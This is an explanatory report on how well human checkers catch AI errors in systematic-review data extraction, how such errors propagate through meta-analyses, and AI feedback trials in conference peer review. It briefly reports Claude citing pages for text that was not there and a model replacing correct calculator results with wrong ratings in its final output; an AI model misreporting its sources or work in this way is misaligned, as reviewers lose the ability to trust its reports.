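*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often people caught errors on a task much like data extraction. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each shown beside an emissions figure for a particular year and category "according to the AI", and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables, so they knew which ones were wrong.

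People caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was garbled, for example by two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. All participants had these rules at the bottom of the screen.

People also rejected correct answers. One suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people accepted it.

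The gap between 82% and 31% affects how much a better model improves the finished table. Suppose a model makes 80 errors. Half are copying slips, which the checker catches 80% of the time, and half are misapplied rules, which the checker catches 31% of the time. If the checker also spoils 1% of the correct entries, about 45 errors remain. If a better model makes no copying slips but still misapplies the rules 40 times, about 37 remain. Halving the model's errors therefore reduces the errors in the finished table by less than a fifth, because the checker misses most of the misapplied rules.

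Current models do make the kind of error that is harder to catch. In the orthopaedic test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 often assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing a patient's first surgery with a later revision. A checker who searches the paper for the technique will find it, but has to understand the study to see that the entry is wrong.

#### Extra effort, early impressions and pay

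Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

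*Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, found that people flagged fewer of the model's suggestions when they had to type a correction. They accepted more wrong suggestions, which the abstract emphasises, but they also wrongly flagged fewer correct ones. The extra work did not lower their overall accuracy, which was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type corrections. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors.

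That result might look even better in a real extraction table, where most entries are right and changing correct entries to wrong ones does more damage. It might also look worse, since one confusing table may account for many of those changes in this experiment. If a team worries mainly about missed errors, it should at least avoid requiring extra work only when a checker disagrees with the model. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

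Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it, so this is weak evidence about whether paying checkers well would help. People spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so a team can't use time per item to tell which entries made a checker hesitate.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct answers to wrong ones. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a similar result in a test where people had to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those who liked AI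 more did worse, but only if they believed their guidance came from an AI rather than from other people.

Trained reviewers would probably catch more than 31% of the rule-based errors, because they would know the rules. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell from their experiment whether participants missed errors because they trusted the AI too much or because they didn't understand the table. But their participants checked only ten tables, and at least four of the ten suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who spends a whole afternoon checking entries, when only one in twelve is wrong, may well become less alert.

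### How much does expertise help?

Experiments on online crowd workers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that looked for it. Many of the studies that found it paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven studies in which experts did a task that matched their real work, three found much weaker automation bias and four found none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

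#### Systematic reviewers with RobotReviewer

*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that best matches the case of trained reviewers. It tested RobotReviewer, a program that rates a trial's risk of bias and highlights the sentences that support its rating. The program used machine learning methods that predate today's chatbots. Two-thirds of the 41 volunteers had completed at least five systematic reviews. Each volunteer assessed four trial reports in random order, two from scratch and two with the program's suggestions already filled in.

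The volunteers left 301 of the 328 suggested judgements (91%) unchanged. They edited the highlighted text more often, keeping 62% of the suggestions as they were, changing part of 35% and replacing 4%. Average time per report fell by 8%, from 824 to 755 seconds. The reduction was 25% in an analysis that compared each person's times with and without the program.

Soboczenski and colleagues had no reference standard, so they could not tell whether the 91% acceptance rate meant that the program was nearly always right or that the reviewers missed many of its errors. If the program was right 91% of the time, the reviewers' 27 changes could have fixed nearly every error. If it was right 80% of the time, it made about 66 errors, and the reviewers caught at most 41% of them.

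Soboczenski and colleagues argue that the reviewers were checking properly, because they still spent more than 12 minutes on each report and often edited the highlights. This makes mindless approval unlikely, but people can spend that time tidying highlighted sentences without looking for contrary evidence elsewhere in the paper, a risk one participant raised. The volunteers had also sought out a study of new technology, so they may have been more willing than most reviewers to accept the model's suggestions.

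#### Teachers and a wrong grade

Researchers have also tested experts in other fields with planted errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The fair grade was 8 for half the teachers, which made the proposed grade too harsh, and 2 for the other half, which made it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposal came from a human colleague or from an AI. Each teacher then gave a grade.

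A teacher who accepted the harsh grade would end up three points from the fair one. On average, teachers ended up 1.38 points away when they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade and 1.58 points away when they thought an AI had, a difference of 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap with a human label.

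For the lenient grade, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. This difference between labels was too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but in a combined analysis the AI label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

For a review team, the gap with the human label may matter more than the extra gap with the AI label. Even with a marked list of answers and a colleague's name on the grade, teachers left almost half of the three-point error in place. Some of this may reflect their own views on grading, since no group graded without seeing a proposed grade. But it suggests that people can be drawn towards any suggested answer, and that a warning about AI would address only part of the problem.

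Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after grading, and they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations. The effect seemed larger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

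It is hard to judge how far this applies to systematic reviews. The teachers were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, which is an advantage over crowd experiments. But each made only one decision, in a survey that rewarded them with a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student received the grade. A harsh grade is also more like a critical peer review than like a wrong number in a table.

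#### Experts can also trust AI too little

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. A reviewer who treats a model's judgment as independent will be too confident when the model agrees, since both may have misread the same ambiguous abstract.

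The trade site DHInsights reports on other experiments, led by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, in which doctors saw an AI's classification of patients and judged how well a treatment worked. The doctors appeared no better than lay people at noticing that the classification was wrong, even when the treatment had no effect.

### What users of CoSLR say about checking

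Requiring a researcher's approval can't ensure that the researcher checks the work. CoSLR, a system built at Tampere University in Finland, helps researchers plan a review, analyse papers and draft a report. It stops at three points, where the researcher must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the report. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 63 people tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

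Twenty-two people (35%) reported high trust, answering 4 or 5. Another 22 chose the middle of the scale, and 19 answered 1 or 2. High trust was somewhat more common among people who did not call themselves researchers (43.5%) than among those who did (30%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

Islam and colleagues take an answer of 4 or 5 to mean that a person would accept the output unchecked. But the question was only about trust, and someone can trust a summary and still check it before publishing. The participants also had no review of their own at stake, and some may never have conducted one. The survey gives a good reason to observe what people do at a checkpoint, but it doesn't show how many would skip the check or how well the more sceptical participants would have checked.

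Islam and colleagues suggest making the checkpoints more demanding where an error would do the most harm. For example, a user might have to open a cited paper or check particular claims against it before moving on. They have not yet tested this.

### Which remedies have people tried?

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The model's suggestion can't influence people's answers if they record them before seeing it. In screening, a person would have to read every record without seeing the model's decisions, which takes as long as screening without the model. A team that only checks a sample of the model's exclusions can get much of the same benefit with little extra work by adding some records the model kept to the sample and hiding all of the model's decisions from the checker.

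When people extract data from a blank table, they give up the time the tool would have saved. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* reports a test of ExaCT, an older extraction tool, on 75 trials. Reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes per trial to extract the data themselves and 13.8 minutes to review and amend the tool's version, so working from a blank table would have added less than three minutes per trial. A team would give up much more time with Claude, which saved a median of 41 minutes per study in the six live reviews. The team could still ask people to fill in only the most important entries first, such as the outcome counts that go into the meta-analysis.

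The benefit of independent extraction over verification is uncertain. In a randomised trial, 26 pairs of people extracted data from six articles each. The error rate was 15% when two people extracted the data independently and then resolved their differences, and 16% when one person extracted the data and the other verified it. Independent extraction took about an hour longer per article. Verification left about 7% more errors in relative terms, whereas the earlier comparison of the two methods found a relative difference of 21.7%. Both studies tested people checking other people's work, and checkers might find a model's fluent, complete-looking table more persuasive than a colleague's.

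People can also change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it was wrong and led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. If a team keeps the answers people gave before seeing the AI's, it can at least spot these changes and have a third person look at them.

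People may also dislike being made to reason about a suggestion before accepting it. Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on design features that push people to do this, known as "cognitive forcing". These features reduced over-reliance, but people rated them as less useful than quicker interfaces. A tool that users rate highly in a survey may therefore be one that makes it easy to accept suggestions without checking them.

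#### Requiring a reason

None of these experiments tested whether requiring a written justification raises the catch rate. The closest evidence is from the study by Beck and colleagues, in which a typing requirement made people less willing to disagree. If reviewers must justify only their corrections, accepting the model's answer takes less work than correcting it. It seems safer to ask for the supporting sentence whether they accept or correct the answer, as the RobotReviewer experiment did, though this would add time to every entry.

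Reasons from the AI might also prompt more scrutiny. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane (2025) used mouse tracking to measure how closely people engaged with AI recommendations while screening creative ideas. Those who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing an idea on objective criteria overruled the AI more often, especially if it had supplied a narrative. This doesn't yet show that explanations help people catch errors, because the additional overrulings may not have been correct.

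#### Links to the source passage

The third method in the randomised trial with 26 pairs was verification using Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links each entry in the table to its place in the paper. Verification with links had an error rate of 17%, compared with 16% without them, and took 20 minutes longer per article. Some of the extra time presumably went into making the links, which a language model could now do. The links also leave a record that others can audit, so they may be worth having even if they don't improve accuracy.

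Links do little to help checkers find omissions, the most common errors in the six live reviews, because a missing entry has no passage to link to. Links can also be false. When Claude missed planted text in the town planning review, it twice cited a page where that text supposedly appeared. Checkers have to open the linked passage and read the text around it, and that reading is the step they are most likely to skip when time is short.

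#### Warning people

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes takes almost no time, and it can reduce the influence of those mistakes on their decisions. Vicente and Matute found this in three experiments in a medical setting, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first experiment, they described the same AI either by how often it was right or by how often it was wrong, and emphasizing errors worked better. This suggests that a review team should tell its checkers that the model gets 80 entries in 1,000 wrong, rather than that it is 92% accurate.

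Warnings could also lead people to change more right answers, as the sceptics did in the emissions experiment. If a warning raised the catch rate from 60% to 70% but also raised the rate of spoiled entries from 1% to 2%, the finished table would have 42 errors instead of 41. Any test of a warning therefore needs to count both the mistakes people catch and the right answers they spoil.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

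A team can measure its own catch rate by planting errors and counting how many its checkers find. Beck and colleagues recommend placing such items throughout a task so that researchers can see whether attention fades and adjust the work. None of the studies above did this during a live review, but a team would need little more than entries with known answers, perhaps from the pilot, and a record of where the planted errors are so it can remove them afterwards.

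Suppose a team plants 50 errors and the checker finds 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If the model made 80 errors of its own, the checker probably missed between 22 and 43 of them. Participants in the emissions experiment spent 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that rate, checking the 50 planted entries would take 40 minutes.

The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of swapped digits but only 31% of misapplied rules, so planting only swapped digits would have made the checking look better than it was. A good set would include omissions, numbers from the wrong group of patients, and entries that break one of the review's own definitions. The set should also be small compared with the table, because a checker who meets errors more often than usual may become more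 vigilant.

The team also needs entries known to be correct, to measure how many of them the checker makes wrong, and this takes a larger sample. If a checker leaves 50 out of 50 correct entries unchanged, the true rate of wrong changes could still be almost 6%. At that rate, the checker would introduce more than 50 errors among 920 correct entries, which is more than they would fix at a 60% catch rate.

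In screening, the team can take some records it knows are eligible, label them "exclude", and mix them into the sample of exclusions that a person checks. The share of these that the person catches shows how far to trust the check when it finds no other mistakes. If the person catches only half, and finds no others in the sample of 300 from the earlier example, up to about 85 studies could have been missed, instead of 42.

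## How does one mistake reach a review's conclusions?

Suppose 100 eligible studies each contain one result that belongs in a meta-analysis. Abstract screening keeps 95% of them, full-text screening keeps 95% of those, and extraction gets 90% of the remaining results right. About 81 correct results reach the analysis (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.812). Screening loses about 10 studies, and extraction leaves about 9 more results wrong or missing.

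People working without AI may do no better. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* rechecked human-made meta-analyses on sexual signals and found that teams had missed at least 10% of the studies they should have used, and 16% of the relevant results in the studies they did use. Together, those rates mean the teams captured at most about 76% of the relevant results.

Lin and Yeh, who built the *meta-pipe* system, calculate that ten stages with 95% accuracy each would be only 60% accurate overall. They add that this overstates the problem, because people correct some mistakes along the way, the statistical software doesn't make the kinds of mistakes a language model makes, and losing one study doesn't necessarily corrupt the data from the others. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, although some disappear at the next stage and others can reverse a result.

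### Which mistakes can a later stage repair?

Reviewers can still remove a study that a screener wrongly kept when they read the full text, or when they extract data and find that it measured something else, but they rarely recover a study that was wrongly excluded.

*AutoSynthesis* (2026) reports a test in which an automated system made both kinds of mistake. The system repeated a published meta-analysis on the persuasiveness of AI-written messages and recovered five of its seven studies. Its search missed one study, and it could not download the full text of the other. Someone checking the screening decisions or the extracted data would not have found either missing study. The system also used a study that measured which messages people preferred rather than which ones persuaded them. The lead author of the original meta-analysis spotted that this study was off topic.

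A wrong exclusion does less harm when the same study appears in several papers. Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues simulated such exclusions in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023). When they removed one paper at random from each of 32 Cochrane reviews, the reviews lost 8% of their papers but only 3% of their studies, because the remaining papers still covered some of the same studies.

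### How one wrong standard deviation takes over a meta-analysis

A standard deviation describes how much the people in a group differ from one another. A standard error describes how precisely the study measured the group's average, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. In a group of 100 people with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1. Papers print either one after the average, so an extractor can easily copy the wrong one.

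Suppose a review pools five trials of a pain treatment, each with 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 10. In one trial, the mean pain score is 3 points lower with treatment, and in the other four there is no difference between the groups. The variance of each trial's difference is 10²/100 + 10²/100 = 2. Each trial's weight is one divided by this variance, or 0.5, so all five count equally and the pooled difference is −3/5 = −0.6.

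Now suppose the extractor enters the first trial's standard error, 1, as its standard deviation. The variance of its difference becomes 1²/100 + 1²/100 = 0.02, and the trial's weight rises to 50.

| | Difference | Weight with correct data | Weight after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | −3 | 0.5 (20%) | 50 (96%) |
| Trials 2 to 5, each | 0 | 0.5 (20%) | 0.5 (1%) |
| Pooled difference (standard error) | | −0.6 (0.63) | −2.9 (0.14) |

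With the correct data, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 0.6, so the treatment may have no effect. After the error, it runs from −3.2 to −2.6, which looks like strong evidence of a benefit. The trial's result of −3 is still correct, but the four trials that found no effect now have less than 4% of the weight together.

These calculations assume that the treatment has the same true effect in every trial. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary, makes the mistake matter less here. With the most common formula, the first trial gets 28% of the weight and the pooled difference is −0.85, with a standard error of 0.98.

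A random-effects model gives much less protection when a team combines trials that used different scales. The team then usually divides each trial's difference by its standard deviation to get a standardised mean difference. In the example, the error changes the first trial's result from −0.3 to −3. Even if all five trials had equal weight, the pooled result would be ten times too large. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a real case in strength training, where the same error turned an effect of 3.1 into 14.1.

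Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, found that a much-cited meta-analysis of recreational football and fitness had treated standard errors as standard deviations in 9 of its 16 results. Correcting the mistake reduced the effect, compared with no exercise, from 1.46 to 0.54, which is still a benefit but about a third of the published size. All nine original papers had clearly stated that they were reporting standard errors.

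The same meta-analysis had found that football improved fitness more than running did, with an effect of 0.68. In the abstract, Sandercock attributes the loss of this finding to the mix-up, but the full results show that the effect was still statistically significant after correction, at 0.29. It became non-significant only when Sandercock also removed two suspected duplicates, which seemed to report largely the same participants as other papers in the analysis.

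Most extraction errors are less damaging. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a check of two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an error, and in 70% of those, the pooled estimate was wrong. In another check, a statistician found errors in half of 42 Cochrane reviews. These errors changed the pooled results but none of the reviews' conclusions.

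### Correct numbers in the wrong place

A model can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong outcome. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, traced several such mistakes to the final report. They compared their own system, MetaRigor, with meta-pipe and two general-purpose coding agents, Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI, on seven published reviews. Each system extracted the data, assessed bias, rated the certainty of the evidence and wrote a report, working from its own earlier output at each stage.

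One of the reviews covered thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot through a tube, in people with large strokes. It needed the number of deaths within 90 days. The SELECT2 trial reported both deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days, and OpenHands CLI entered the hospital deaths as the 90-day deaths.

| Deaths in SELECT2 | Thrombectomy | Medical care alone | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
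| In hospital (entered by mistake) | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 44 of 174 (25.3%) | 0.93 |
| Within 90 days (needed) | 68 of 177 (38.4%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | 0.93 |

The relative risk happens to be almost the same with the hospital figures, so the pooled relative risk might barely change. But the trial would get only about half its proper weight, because those figures include fewer deaths. The absolute benefit would also look smaller, at 1.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients instead of 3.1.

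The bias assessment did not reveal the mistake, because OpenHands CLI rated the incorrect result at high risk of bias, the same rating MetaRigor gave the correct one. But part of that assessment concerns missing data, and the hospital figures cover 352 patients while the 90-day figures cover 348, so a rating based on the hospital figures may not apply to the 90-day figures. A supplementary table in the final report still listed the hospital deaths as deaths within 90 days.

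The second error was in meta-pipe's data for another trial in the same review, RESCUE-Japan LIMIT. In the thrombectomy group, 36 patients had died or needed constant care at 90 days, but meta-pipe recorded 58 and used that number in the statistical calculations and the material for the report. If the other counts were correct, this multiplied the trial's relative risk by 1.6. A treatment that cut the risk by 20% would then appear to raise it by 29%. A bias assessment can't be expected to catch this error because it doesn't involve checking the copied numbers.

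Lin and Yeh designed meta-pipe for Anthropic's Claude and had not tested it with other companies' models, but Xie and colleagues ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The error may therefore be weak evidence of how meta-pipe performs on Claude. The developers of a competing system also chose both traced errors as illustrations, so the errors show how mistakes spread but not how often they do.

Missing results also affect later steps of a review. For another outcome in the stroke review, Codex CLI returned data from only one of six trials, so it had no bias assessment for the other five, too few trials to pool, and no complete rating of certainty. A reader can notice this failure more easily than a wrong number in a finished table.

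A later stage can replace a correct result with a wrong one. In a version of MetaRigor without its usual task instructions, the model used a calculator eight times to help rate the certainty of evidence. All eight results were correct, but the model replaced four of them with wrong ratings in its final output. In one case, it changed a "serious" concern about imprecision to "not serious" because the confidence interval excluded the possibility of no effect, but it ignored whether the trials had enough participants.

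#### Wrong pairings in GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL

In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested how well models keep related facts together. They gave 52 papers from five fields to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL. All the papers reported statistical associations, such as the one between compassion and burnout. They scored the models' answers with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

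The models averaged 0.70 when they had to find a study's sample size and 0.26 when they had to pair each predictor with its outcome. They scored zero when they also had to attach the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size.

Many of the parts were right even when the combination was wrong. Of 4,430 wrong answers on tasks that involved pairing variables, 688 had simply swapped the predictor and the outcome. In a subset of 2,403 wrong answers, 518 had a correct pair but took the method, condition or effect size from a different analysis in the same paper. The models also left out more results when a paper reported many of them. Recall on the hardest task fell from 45% in papers with up to five results to 32% in papers with more than 30. (These figures don't fit with a score of zero on that task, so Tan and D'Souza presumably counted matches more loosely here.)

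Small gaps in the extracted data then made the totals wrong. The models' count of studies with more than 100 participants was correct in only 20% of attempts, although their underlying extraction scored 0.66. They had no calculator or code, so some of these failures may be arithmetic errors. One person wrote all the reference answers, which adds uncertainty.

The rate of swaps may not apply to clinical trials, where it is usually clear which group received the treatment. But if an extractor did swap the two groups in the first pain trial, that trial's result would become +3 and the pooled difference would reverse direction, from −0.6 to +0.6. The swap would also be easy to miss because every copied number appears in the paper, as with the figures from the wrong year or category in the emissions experiment.

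### When does a missed study change the answer?

Losing studies at random makes a review's pooled estimate less precise but leaves it right on average, while losing them systematically can bias it. Suppose a model tends to exclude trials whose abstracts don't mention the outcome of interest, and researchers tend to leave disappointing outcomes out of their abstracts. The review would then lose mostly trials in which the treatment failed, and a larger search would not fix this.

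Extraction errors follow the same pattern. Copying slips that raise some results and lower others partly cancel out across many trials. But if a model enters hospital deaths instead of total deaths for every trial that reports them, all those counts will be too low, however many trials there are. Entering standard errors as standard deviations is also a systematic error, because it always exaggerates a standardised effect.

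When there are few trials, losing even one at random can change the pooled estimate noticeably. In the pain example with correct data, losing one of the four trials that found no difference changes the pooled difference from −0.6 to −0.75, and losing the first trial changes it to 0. The conclusion stays the same in both cases because the confidence interval still includes zero.

*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall et al., 2019) removed trials from 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses to test how shortcuts by a review team affect the results. The table shows how much three of these shortcuts changed the pooled odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect.

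| Shortcut | Trials lost | Changed by less than 5% | Changed by 5% to 20% | Changed by 20% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed | 11% | 81% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| Leave out trials with under 50 people | 23% | 68% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Search only the last ten years | 54% | 39% | 13% | 18% | 30% |

The 11% loss from searching only PubMed, the main free database of medical papers, is close to what a single screener in the crowd trial missed. Searching only PubMed changed the statistical significance of 6.5% of the meta-analyses. In about 10% of them, the result moved by at least 20% or there was no data left. For comparison, Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which guideline developers and policymakers would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a quick review.

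None of the shortcuts pushed the results consistently in one direction. That is reassuring, but a model's wrong exclusions may not resemble these losses. Small trials have little weight, so losing 23% of trials at random would probably do more harm than leaving out the smallest ones. The typical meta-analysis in the study had only four trials, which helps explain why the shortcuts left so many with no data.

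The simulation by Kusa and colleagues removed papers at random. Removing one paper from each review reduced recall to 92% and changed 38 of 824 outcomes, or 4.6%. Removing five reduced recall to 63% and changed 24% of outcomes. Of the 200 outcomes that changed when five papers were removed, 80 had no data left, and only about eight of the others seem to have reversed direction. Half of the 824 outcomes had relied on one or two studies. A review team that loses a few studies is therefore more likely to have no data on a minor outcome than to recommend the wrong treatment.

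Other checks looked at missed studies and extraction errors together. For *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), experienced reviewers repeated ten human-made reviews from full-text screening onwards. At first, eight of the ten pooled results differed from the originals by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its confidence interval. After the team resolved discrepancies in screening and data, five still did. But the direction or significance differed in only one review at first and in none by the end.

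Those ten reviews were unusually well reported, because Hamilton and colleagues needed enough detail to repeat them. Hamilton and colleagues also describe a less reassuring study by Ford and colleagues of eight reviews on drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of those reviews had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. The study also found 80 extraction errors. Correcting all these errors changed the result by at least 10% in five of 16 meta-analyses and reversed the statistical significance of four. Some results also changed significance when otto-SR added studies and corrected data in 12 Cochrane reviews.

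### Retracted trials and the guidelines that rely on them

A review can also go wrong because a trial it includes is unreliable, even if everyone copies the data correctly. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a project known as VITALITY, identified 1,330 retracted trials. About 71% of the retractions involved problems with the data. The project found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of these trials in a meta-analysis, and recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

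Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, changed its statistical significance in 16.0%, and did both in 3.9%. It changed the size of the effect by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most vulnerable, and 5% of those affected had no trials left.

These figures apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial. Xu and colleagues say that each retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that entered a meta-analysis. They found no meta-analysis that included any of the other three-quarters of retracted trials.

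Guideline panels that rely on a review can repeat its mistakes. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on 68 reviews whose results had changed substantially. Some of the affected results probably made no difference to the advice. For example, one review of drugs for nausea after surgery had favoured granisetron over droperidol, but the difference disappeared when the researchers removed retracted trials. The guideline that cited the review had not used that result.

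The same guideline said that valid meta-analyses had established the safety of anti-nausea drugs. All eight of the review's trials on dizziness after droperidol had since been retracted, so no evidence on that side effect remained. In such cases, a reader of the guideline can't easily tell that some of the supporting evidence has been retracted.

Some of this was avoidable, since 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Software can look up each included trial in a database of retractions just before a review is published. But half of the retractions took more than 21 months, so many will come after a review is finished. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites evidence that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. Repeating the lookup after publication would help if someone were responsible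 for acting on the results.

### Which checks would catch these errors?

#### Source links

MetaRigor links every extracted number to a passage in the source and rejects a result if any of its links fails. Xie and colleagues' published scores for the results before and after this step imply that it removed 10 of 209 results, of which six were wrong and four were right. That left 29 of the 35 wrong results in place.

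That gain is modest, but about what one would expect. The SELECT2 hospital deaths appear in the paper exactly as OpenHands CLI entered them, so a link to them would work perfectly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a valid link doesn't prove that the passage supports the answer. A person checking the link should confirm which outcome, group and time point the number belongs to before checking the digits.

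#### Range checks

A range check catches impossible values, such as more deaths than patients, and suspicious ones, such as a standard deviation of 1 in one trial and 10 in the rest. It would probably not have caught the SELECT2 error, since both sets of death counts are plausible.

Flagging effects of about 3 or more would have caught three of the nine mistakes in the football meta-analysis. Sandercock found the other six only by opening the original papers, so one mix-up is a good reason to check every standard deviation in the table.

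Meta-pipe combines range checks with the model's own confidence ratings to decide which entries a person should review. Lin and Yeh say nobody has tested whether those ratings match the system's actual accuracy, so this method has the same weakness as screening in which a person checks only the uncertain records.

#### Sensitivity analyses

In a leave-one-out analysis, software repeats the meta-analysis with each trial removed in turn. In the pain example, with the wrong standard deviation entered, removing the first trial changes the result from −2.9 to 0, while removing any other trial hardly changes it. This shows which trial someone should reread. A team short of time could use the same analysis to decide which entries to check first.

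The method works less well when many entries share an error. Removing one trial from the football meta-analysis would still leave at least eight wrong results. It also cannot restore a missing trial, but a team can calculate what result such a trial would need to have to change the conclusion. In the correct pain example, a sixth trial of the same size would need a difference of about −3.8 to make the pooled benefit statistically significant. If the team thinks such a result is plausible, it has reason to search the excluded studies again.

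Meta-pipe also copies the pooled results straight from the statistical software into the report, so the language model can't invent them. This prevents the kind of overwriting that happened with MetaRigor's calculator, but it doesn't detect or correct a count that was already wrong in the data, such as the 58 events.

#### Keeping unresolved items visible

When a paper is ambiguous or its figures conflict, MetaRigor labels the result unresolved and passes that label on to later stages. This seems better than making the model choose a number, because readers can see the gap and someone can go back to the paper. Xie and colleagues followed these labels through only two reviews, and in both the labels reached the final output.

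The labels may become more important as models change. When Xie and colleagues ran MetaRigor on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of delivered results that were correct rose from 85% to 93%, but the share of all reported results that it delivered correctly fell from 87% to 69%. People checking its work would have had fewer wrong numbers to find but many more gaps to fill.

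## What happened when conferences put AI feedback and AI reviews into peer review?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used a model to comment privately on human reviews in 2025, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) placed labelled AI reviews beside the human ones for its 2026 conference. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) compares the two trials and points out that in both, people kept formal authority over decisions.

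### ICLR 2025: private comments on a reviewer's work

Authors at AI conferences often complain about short, vague reviews that call a paper "not novel" without naming any earlier work it resembles. ICLR's organisers and researchers at Stanford built the Review Feedback Agent to address vague criticism, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the system and its randomised trial in the preprint *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a later version of which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

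After a reviewer submitted a review, the software waited an hour in case the reviewer was still fixing typos. It then sent the review and the paper, without the reviewer's scores, through a chain of five copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different instructions. Two "actors" separately picked out comments that needed work and drafted a suggestion for each. An "aggregator" merged their lists, a "critic" corrected or removed suggestions that were wrong, unclear or nitpicking, and a "formatter" laid out the result. Each run took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

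The suggestions then had to pass four reliability tests, also run by language models. The feedback had to suggest an improvement instead of just praising the reviewer, address the reviewer and not the authors, add something to what the reviewer had written, and follow the right format. If it failed, the whole chain ran again, and if it failed a second time, the reviewer received no feedback.

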